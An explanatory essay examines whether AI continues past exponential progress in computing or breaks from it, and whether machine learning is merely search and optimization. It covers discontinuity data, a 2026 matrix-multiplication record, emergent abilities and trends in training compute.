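# Is AI a break with past technological progress, and is it "just search and optimization"?

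## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as using language, recognizing images, writing software and proving theorems. The field dates from the 1950s, and for much of its history researchers wrote their systems' rules by hand. Since the early 2010s the leading approach has been machine learning, in which engineers supply examples and a general procedure, and a computer uses them to work out the rules. Progress has since been fast enough that informed people disagree about whether AI is another general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, or a change without precedent.

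People often make two arguments together for a calmer view of AI. One holds that AI continues decades of exponential progress in computing and so is not a singular transformation. The other holds that machine learning is only search and optimization, whose limits computer scientists already know. The arguments have different premises, and both depend on a few technical ideas.

### Exponential growth and Moore's law

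A quantity grows exponentially when its increase over a given period is proportional to its size. If it starts at N and doubles every T years, then after t years it is N × 2^(t/T). With a doubling time of two years, 1 becomes 32 after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and about a million after forty, and half of that million is added in the last two years. But the percentage growth rate stays the same throughout, so the curve has no point where it "takes off".

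The computer scientist Ed Felten compares growth rates in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computers have improved much faster. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Felten uses the popular version, in which the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, or grow by about 60% a year. Fifty years of that is 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold gain.

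Two other curves are easy to confuse with this one. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out exponential and then flattens as it nears a limit; Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic that runs out of people to infect. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Mathematicians call the point where the quantity becomes infinite a singularity, and exponential growth never reaches one. Futurists borrowed the word for a moment when machine intelligence would surpass human understanding.

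### How current AI systems work

In ordinary programming, a person writes the procedure, and the computer applies it to data to produce an output. Domingos's lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, show machine learning as the reverse, where the computer takes data and the desired outputs and produces the procedure.

That procedure is usually a neural network, a very long formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation such as replacing a negative total with zero. Engineers stack the units in layers, so the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Large networks have many billions of weights, whose values largely determine what the networks do.

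Training sets a network's weights by small corrections. A toy network with a single weight, w, predicts w times its input. If the right answer for the input 3 is 6 and w starts at 1, the prediction is 3. A formula called the loss function turns the error into a penalty, here the squared error, (3 − 6)² = 9. Calculus gives the slope of the penalty as w changes, here −18, so raising w slightly lowers the penalty. The training program raises w by a hundredth of the slope's size, to 1.18. The prediction rises to 3.54 and the penalty falls to about 6.1. After enough such steps, w settles near 2. Real training corrects billions of weights at once, over enormous collections of examples, which is why it needs so much computing power.

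A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is roughly three quarters of a word. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the text predictor into an assistant. To make a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success, and the model learns to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. For example, the model might issue a command to run a program, receive the result as new text, and use that result to choose its next command.

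Researchers measure all of this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score leaves out a lot of information. In a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. An employer could use the first kind of agent for the tasks it handles but could do little with the second, even though both have the same score.

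By late 2026 AI systems can do long stretches of skilled work with little supervision. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available coding agents a statement of scope, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written article-length drafts and computer-checkable proofs on subjects from optimization to thermodynamics and catalysis. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that reviewing everything would take them months. They also recount OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to produce a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Converting the proof into a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. Performance is less even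 where nobody can readily check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. Narayanan's measurements show that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

### The continuity claim

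The first argument has three premises.

1. Computing has improved exponentially for decades.
2. Today's AI is a product of that improvement.
3. What continues a trend is not a break with it.

Therefore, AI is not a singular transformation.

Felten supplies the first premise in a post, but notes that many things grow exponentially, including bank balances and national economies, so only the rate of growth makes computing remarkable. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) supplies the second premise by describing AI as the fourth wave in a fifty-year sequence. In its account, personal computers automated data processing, the internet opened up access to information, mobile phones made communication constant, and AI now automates the processing of knowledge.

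Makrehchi also supports the third premise with historical examples. The printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons all caused upheaval that institutions eventually absorbed. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, adds an example from the computer industry. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. The doubling time stayed roughly constant, even though this feedback loop was a candidate for runaway progress.

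Writers who see AI as continuous with past technology differ in how much they rule out. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), probably the best-known statement of this view, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to have large economic and social effects, spread over decades, and reject a sudden takeoff. Their model is the electrification of factories. Narayanan points out that owners first put electric generators where the steam engine had stood, gained little, and needed some forty years to reorganize production around portable power. He adds that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. Makrehchi endorses continuity less fully, calling AI predictable in its median effects but with "singularity-class tail risks".

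These writers also track different things. Felten follows the speed of computers, Makrehchi a series of products, and Narayanan and Kapoor the pace at which a society adopts inventions. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, looks at users, who in his view are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The first premise is about machines and the conclusion is usually about society, so the argument relies heavily on the third premise to connect them. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay by a critic, challenges that connection. It grants that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show that the technology belongs with its predecessors.

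The futurist Ray Kurzweil shows how much depends on that step. He accepts that computing improves exponentially and that AI is the result, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he keeps his old prediction of human-level AI by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts his prediction for 2045, that people will merge with their machines and multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold. This prediction requires only that the same exponential curve continue, without a jump.

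### The search-and-optimization claim

The second argument has the same form.

1. Machine learning is search and optimization.
2. Computer science has proved or conjectured limits on both.
3. Those limits bind AI at levels that matter.

Therefore, expectations of radical capability are mistaken.

Loosely, to search is to try candidates until one meets a goal, and to optimize is to find the input that makes some function as small or as large as possible. A chess program searches when it examines possible moves. Training the toy network above is optimization, since it looks for the weight with the smallest penalty. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, built a popular book around the structure that schools of machine learning share. According to Computational Complexity's *The Master Algorithm* (2016), each school has a way to represent its models, a measure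 of how good they are, and a main tool for optimizing them. Some people also defend the "only" in the claim. If an AI company announced a system that had built its own successor, Narayanan says, this might mean that a language model proposed many small design changes and an automatic test kept the ones that worked. He calls that "glorified hyperparameter search", where hyperparameters are the settings that engineers choose before training.

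The limits in the second premise come mostly from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The standard example is the travelling salesman, who must visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 60 million billion. There are better methods than trying every trip, but no known method stays fast on all large cases. Checking whether a proposed route is shorter than a given length, however, is quick. NP-complete problems have this combination of answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find, and most experts believe, without a proof, that no fast general method for solving them exists. Other limits have been proved. Those listed in iohanngrig's *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* include the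 "no free lunch" result, that no optimization method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, and lower bounds on how many examples a learner needs.

Such results are attractive in this debate because they apply to any program, whoever or whatever wrote it. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on the investment firm's blog, argues against talk of superintelligence on the grounds that humans face hard problems everywhere and a much cleverer machine would face them in the same way.

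The third premise is that the walls are close enough to matter. Naam tries to quantify this by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself (a factor of √2). The next improvement would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, adding up to one further doubling in total. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the general argument step by step in order to reject it. The argument is that most tasks worth doing are computationally hard and that hard problems are solvable only at small sizes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals, earns only slightly more by it, and changes little in the long run. Gwern considers every one of these steps questionable or false. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google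 DeepMind, disputes the premise from experience. Walczak, who disagrees with him, quotes him in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* as saying that AI has already gone "way beyond" what complexity theorists would lead one to expect of classical computers, with protein folding as his example.

Domingos does not clearly belong to either side. In ITIF's *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said that AI "is all about solving what are called NP-complete problems", which is about as strong a version of the first premise as anyone has given. He concluded that people can stay in control of a machine of any intelligence if answers are far easier to check than to find, because they can let the machine find the answers and then check them themselves. He also thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had a ceiling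 well below human-level general intelligence. This was his judgement of the methods of the day, and he cited no theorem for it.

### Why the claims are independent

Whether AI progress stays on its established trend is a separate question from whether computational limits hold it back. The positions above cover some combinations of answers, and two more writers help cover the rest. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that minds greater than human would create still greater ones on ever shorter time scales. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, commented on Felten's post to dispute the claim that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. He wrote that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He granted that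 limits must eventually end the acceleration, and asked whether there was still room for growth to reach 10% or 100% a year first.

| | Computational limits bind at levels that matter | Computational limits do not bind there, or not yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress stays on the established trend** | Naam: steady doublings continue, and hard problems prevent a takeoff | Kurzweil: the steady exponential itself leads to a singularity. Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute): institutions set the pace |
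| **Progress speeds up beyond it** | A fast rise, then a stall against hard problems | Vinge (*The Coming Technological Singularity*): each generation of minds builds the next one faster. Christiano (Princeton CITP): growth rates may have room to rise again |

Kurzweil shares a cell with Narayanan and Kapoor, even though they disagree about nearly everything that would matter to a government or a worker. They share it because Narayanan thinks the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the computer. He gives the example of new medical treatments, which need clinical trials with thousands of patients over ten to fifteen years, and no amount of calculation in a laboratory can replace those trials. He disagrees with Kurzweil about how quickly a capability changes the world once it exists, and neither a graph of computing power nor a theorem about the travelling salesman problem can settle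 that.

The lower left cell has no name in it, but the position is coherent. AI could surpass human researchers within a few years, much sooner than any earlier trend would suggest, and its progress could then slow sharply because the remaining problems are too hard for any computer. Someone who expected this would reject the continuity claim and accept much of the search-and-optimization claim.

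## What counts as a discontinuity

The continuity argument depends on its third premise, that what continues a trend is not a break with it. In this debate, "break" can mean a jump in level, a change of slope, faster-than-exponential growth, or a change in kind. A long record of steady progress is good evidence against some of these but almost none against others.

### Four meanings of a break

A jump in level happens when a measure lands far above the point its old trend would have reached by that date. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, expresses the size of a jump in years. Suppose a measure stood at y₁ in year t₁, had been rising by r a year, and reached y₂ in year t₂. The jump is then

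(y₂ − y₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁) years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years it puts progress ahead of the earlier trend. For example, if a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the quantity has been growing exponentially, the calculation uses its logarithm.

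A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress, and the level need not jump. If the yearly gain goes from r₁ to r₂, then s years later the measure is (r₂/r₁ − 1) × s years ahead of its old trend. Doubling the rate puts it ten years ahead after a decade. The change was sharper for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year until about 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Each year on the new trend brought as much progress as about fourteen years on the old one. When data points are sparse, a change of slope this sharp is hard to tell from a jump.

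Faster-than-exponential growth is mainly of interest in its hyperbolic form, which has the formula

y = a + b / (T − t),

where t is the date and a, b and T are constants, with b positive. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the fraction grows beyond any limit. Pick any level M above a, however large, and the curve passes it at the date T − b/(M − a), which is always earlier than T. With a = 0 and b = T = 20, this is the earlier example of ever-shorter doublings that all fit into twenty years. An exponential curve also passes every level sooner or later, but there is no date by which it has passed them all.

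The difference comes from the slope. When a = 0, the slope of the hyperbola is b/(T − t)², which equals y²/b. Dividing by y gives a percentage growth rate of y/b, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the level. A growth rate that rises more slowly can avoid the infinity. The function e^(t²) eventually exceeds every exponential because its growth rate, 2t, rises without limit, but it is finite on every date.

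A change in kind, which no formula defines, happens when something becomes possible that was not possible before, so earlier values give no basis for extrapolation. A reader commenting on Felten's first post at Princeton CITP described the Singularity this way, as the point where software can solve any problem without guidance from a human operator. Two people can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a change in kind has occurred, because they disagree about what matters.

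### Felten's argument against a singularity

Felten says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to grow hyperbolically and reach a literal singularity. He adds that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially.

The second point is too strong. Christiano's figures for human population growth count against it, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives a stranger counterexample. The size of the British Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the SS Great Eastern, a passenger steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

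So Felten's conclusion holds even though one of his reasons fails. Hyperbolic growth does occur for long stretches, and in the physical world it has to stop before T. But that limit rules out little of what people worry about. Christiano replied that most people would consider a large enough rise in growth rates a singularity, even if it were finite.

Felten's second post for CITP addressed exponential growth. Decades of Moore's law, he wrote, had not fundamentally changed human existence, because each doubling brings a smaller improvement in the things people care about, such as health. His example from AI is chess, where strength is measured in Elo points and a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years, the best programs gained Elo points along a nearly straight line, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If designing better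 machines is like playing better chess, a machine's rate of improvement would rise only in proportion to the logarithm of its intelligence. Over time T, its intelligence would grow like T × log T, which is only slightly faster than a straight line.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. A program that gains Elo points steadily is therefore also improving its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially.

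The T × log T result also depends entirely on Felten's assumption about the rate of improvement. Growth would be exponential if that rate were proportional to intelligence itself, and would follow the hyperbola above if it were proportional to the square of intelligence. Felten accepts that nobody can know for sure which relationship applies to designing machines, and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. That seems a fair reply to I. J. Good, the British mathematician who wrote in 1965 that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" produce one, but it leaves the question open.

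Chess also shows that programs can overtake people without a large jump in progress, which Felten's argument does not address. AI Impacts found no jump as large as ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, the period in which programs overtook the best human players.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, including bridge spans and deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen contained one equal to a century or more. The group counted 88 jumps of at least ten years. Many came from short or noisy records, in which a new point can easily land decades ahead of a fitted line. Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, therefore judged in each case whether the new point was clearly outside any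 plausible continuation of the old trend. Ten jumps met that standard and were also equal to more than a century of progress.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
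| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
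| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These counts cannot serve as a base rate. AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many of them replies to questions it had posted on Facebook and Quora. Because it was looking for jumps, it describes the result as a loose upper bound on how common they are. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a clear jump of more than a century of progress. A random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer, although the group examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

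The size of a discontinuity, measured in years of earlier progress, also depends on the trend assumed for that progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. The estimate of 7,000 years for this jump assumes that the earlier improvement was exponential, and a straight line through the same rounded figures would give about three million. The estimate of 400 years for the Great Eastern assumes that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. On the Royal Navy's hyperbolic trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

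A large jump also doesn't imply a large effect on the world, and a technology can transform society without one. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air but achieved little militarily. The printing press changed Europe, but AI Impacts found no unusual jump in the number of books when it arrived. Book production did grow faster, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

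Jumps and changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Grace counted fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. She offered this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, but that progress need not last. Egyptian pyramids went from the 62.5 metres of Djoser's to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

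Only two of the trends concerned AI, chess and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years of progress ahead of earlier entries in the same image recognition contest. The researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with, so the comparison is weak evidence about how smoothly AI develops.

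### One record, several answers

A recent example from mathematics shows how much the size of a jump depends on the baseline. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers constantly multiply matrices to draw graphics and run neural networks. The schoolbook method for multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.807, and theorists have competed to lower the exponent ever since. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 means a trillion steps, 2.807 about 170 billion, 2.371 about three billion, and 2.25 one billion.

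Most of the early progress came quickly. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists past results, which show that the record exponent was down to 2.375477 by 1990. The next 34 years lowered it only to 2.371339. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reached 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They reformulated the standard approach as an optimization problem with about seven million adjustable parameters, and used Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve to improve the program that solved it. At the average rate from 1990 to 2024, a gain of that size would have taken about sixteen months. This one came roughly two years after the previous record, so progress was, if anything, slightly slower than before.

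Then in October 2026, as part of a large release of AI-generated proofs, OpenAI proved a bound of 2.25 for the complex numbers. Mathematicians also want such results for every field, meaning every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bound for all fields was 2.371054886, almost the same as the previous bound.

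The October drop in the exponent, from 2.371177 to 2.25, was 0.1212. How many years of progress that equals depends on the period used for comparison. From 1990 to 2024 the exponent fell by 0.004138, or about 0.00012 a year, and at that rate the drop would have taken about a thousand years. From 1969 to 2024 it fell by 0.436, or 0.0079 a year, and at that rate the drop would have taken about fifteen. The same calculation applies to two older records.

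| Result | Fall in the exponent | Earlier trend used | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 0.258 | 1969–1979 | about 92 |
| 1990 | 0.104 | 1969–1986 | about 1 |
| October 2026, complex numbers | 0.121 | 1990–2024 | about 1,000 |
| October 2026, complex numbers | 0.121 | 1969–2024 | about 15 |
| October 2026, bound then proved for every field | 0.0001 | 1990–2024 | about 1 |

The largest fall in the history of the problem came in 1981, but by this method it measures less than a tenth of the one in October 2026. The 1990 fall was nearly as large as the latest one, but it measures very little because it followed two decades of rapid progress. Measuring a jump in years means dividing its size by the earlier rate of progress, so a long lull beforehand can raise the result as much as a great discovery can.

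For the October result, a thousand years seems the better answer if the question is how surprised someone following the record should have been, which is what most people have in mind. Progress slowed so much after 1990 that an average going back to 1969 doesn't describe the rate either before or after the slowdown. AI Impacts makes similar judgements when it decides whether to treat a bent trend as one curve or two lines. Fifteen years is a reasonable answer if the question is how unusual the step was in the whole history of the problem.

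The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. The gap in results between the complex numbers and other fields lasted about two weeks. By October 22, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gave a version of the proof with an exponent of 2.25 for every field, so a measure that had advanced by one year's worth of progress had now advanced by a thousand years' worth. The time that real computers need to multiply matrices did not change. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger without limit, and Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that these results would not alter practical computing.

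The next result fits the description of a change in kind. On November 24 OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the exact exponent, so no method can do better. Researchers had known from the beginning that the exponent is at least 2, because the result has n² entries, but in more than fifty years nobody had proved a higher bound. The earlier rate of progress on the lower bound was therefore zero, and the jump can't be expressed in years of earlier progress because that would require dividing by zero. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called the lower bound a bigger shock than the value itself. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the subject. Bill Gasarch, who had been following the record closely, had wondered how long 2.25 would stand. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound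 on Matrix Mult* (2026), he admitted it had never occurred to him that someone might prove 2.25 optimal.

### Thresholds and emergent abilities

Some jumps come from gradual improvement that doesn't affect a record until it passes a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Grace points out that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range without affecting the speed record for crossing the ocean. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, the record jumped because it now included all their accumulated gains in speed.

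The ballistic missile of 1957 is a purer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must leave at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to succeed was certain to break the record by a huge margin. The jump was real, but Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted it.

Benchmarks for language models can create the same effect. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and scores a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it will answer about one question in a thousand correctly. Its score rises to 11% when its accuracy per token is 80%, to 35% at 90%, and to 90% at 99%. Someone plotting only the final score would see a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even if the accuracy per token had risen in a straight line.

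Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to such curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero on short arithmetic problems, and the score rose sharply once the models reached about 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues also warned that strict scoring of long answers could make gradual improvement look like emergence.

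Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo took up that warning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they gave GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems partial credit, based on how many tokens would need to change to make each answer right, the sudden rise became smooth. In a large collection of benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the reported cases of emergence came from two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct multiple-choice answer. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

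This showed that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produces every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, the penalty that training reduces, instead of by their size. On several benchmarks, models performed no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. The same pattern appeared with scores that give partial credit.

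The right score also depends on what the user needs. A bookkeeper can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten, and a mathematical proof with one false step is not a proof. For tasks like these, the all-or-nothing score is the appropriate one, and the model does become useful abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a second measure that, like the record of rocket speeds, might have given warning of the change.

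### Choosing the measure afterwards

Whether such a warning would be available in time is part of a long dispute between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expects very fast but continuous change. He thinks AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and that people will notice the economic effects of the mediocre kind. He therefore forecasts that world output will complete a doubling over some four-year period, which means growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive change could come with much less economic warning, and that the smooth curves people cite were mostly chosen in hindsight.

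A reader's comment at Astral Codex Ten illustrates the complaint with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The commenter accepts that its progress would have looked continuous on a graph of Elo ratings if the graph covered only Go, only DeepMind's own office, and only about four of the 54 years people had worked on the problem, but says the win came without warning to everyone outside that office. The commenter concludes that someone can always look back and find a measure, group or period that gives a more or less straight line. A participant in the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* says the same about explosives, arguing that nobody would have thought of drawing that particular line before nuclear weapons.

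The complaint is partly right. The Great Eastern looks far less abrupt on a hyperbola, and nuclear weapons show no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. But "always" is too strong. According to Maier, OpenAI's collection already contained a bound below 2.258 for matrix multiplication in late September 2026, a little before the bound of 2.25. Someone inside the company could therefore have seen the record fall in two steps, but the first step alone was equal to more than 900 years of progress. Anyone who can search for a smooth measure after the event can also search for one that jumps, and the history of technology contains many of them.

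AI Impacts' data give some support to Christiano's view of where jumps occur. He expects smooth progress wherever many people are competing to improve the thing that matters, since somebody will usually have built a slightly worse version first. The sixteen trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six that came closer to tracking what the product was for averaged 0.3. Six trends is a small sample, and Grace left open whether more effort makes progress smoother. The matrix-multiplication record fits his view less well, because experts had competed to improve that exact number for decades, although few people had a financial stake in it.

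Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more careful version of the objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object that the graph does not show which height on the line corresponds to an important event. This is a serious problem for the continuity argument, since it applies even when the trend is smooth and everyone chose the measure in advance. The chess ratings gave good forecasts of future chess ratings, but predicting when computers would beat the world champion also required the champion's rating on the same scale, and most human abilities have no such scale.

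Christiano and Yudkowsky did once both forecast whether an AI would reach the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, with Christiano giving it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability, someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should now favour him by about two to one.

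## Exponential growth in computing, and where AI left the old trend

The first premise of the continuity claim is the improvement of computers, which has one of the longest records of any trend in technology. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared machines by how much calculation they could do, starting from clerks with pen and paper. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the standard used. He also found a sharp break around the Second World War, after which progress was much faster, so the steady exponential is about eighty years old.

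Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) traces the curve back further, through integrated circuits, transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical calculators. By his figures, the computing speed that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. That is faster than exponential growth, but recent data do not show the acceleration continuing. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

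The second premise is that today's AI is a product of this improvement. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), claiming that AI programs improve at the rate that researchers get faster machines. He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to do what the human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second, and predicted that cheap machines would be that fast in the 2020s.

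Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of the argument in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In his account of seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made quick gains, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. Chess researchers had hoped to capture how masters think, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and traced it to the falling cost of computation. If he is right, AI is a product of the old trend in computing, provided researchers use general methods that can take advantage of it.

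But Sutton's lesson is about using more computation, which can come from higher spending as well as falling prices. Moravec wrote that from about 1960 to 1990, the typical AI program had roughly a million instructions per second to work with, because researchers moved to cheaper computers as fast as computers improved. Most AI programs therefore got little benefit from Moore's law during those thirty years. After about 2010, researchers did the opposite and moved to more expensive computers.

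### The change of slope around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than a hundred milestone systems, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (1.5× per year), roughly the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 5.7 months (4.3× per year).

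The data show no jump in training compute at the changeover, only a faster growth rate afterward. Over twelve years, the old rate would have multiplied compute by roughly 100, while the new rate multiplied it by about 40 million. By 2022, training compute was some 33 years ahead of its earlier trend.

The exact rates are uncertain. The figure for the years before 2010 rests on only 19 systems and fits poorly with Moravec's thirty-year standstill. OpenAI researchers had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while another analyst found more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues reconcile these results by treating a few very large corporate models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate series that started far above the rest and doubled about every ten months. They admit that they chose these models by intuition. Epoch AI leaves two later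 versions of AlphaGo out of its trend for the largest models, because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. These choices change the estimate by months, which is small compared with the difference between 21 months and six. Epoch AI currently estimates growth of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months.

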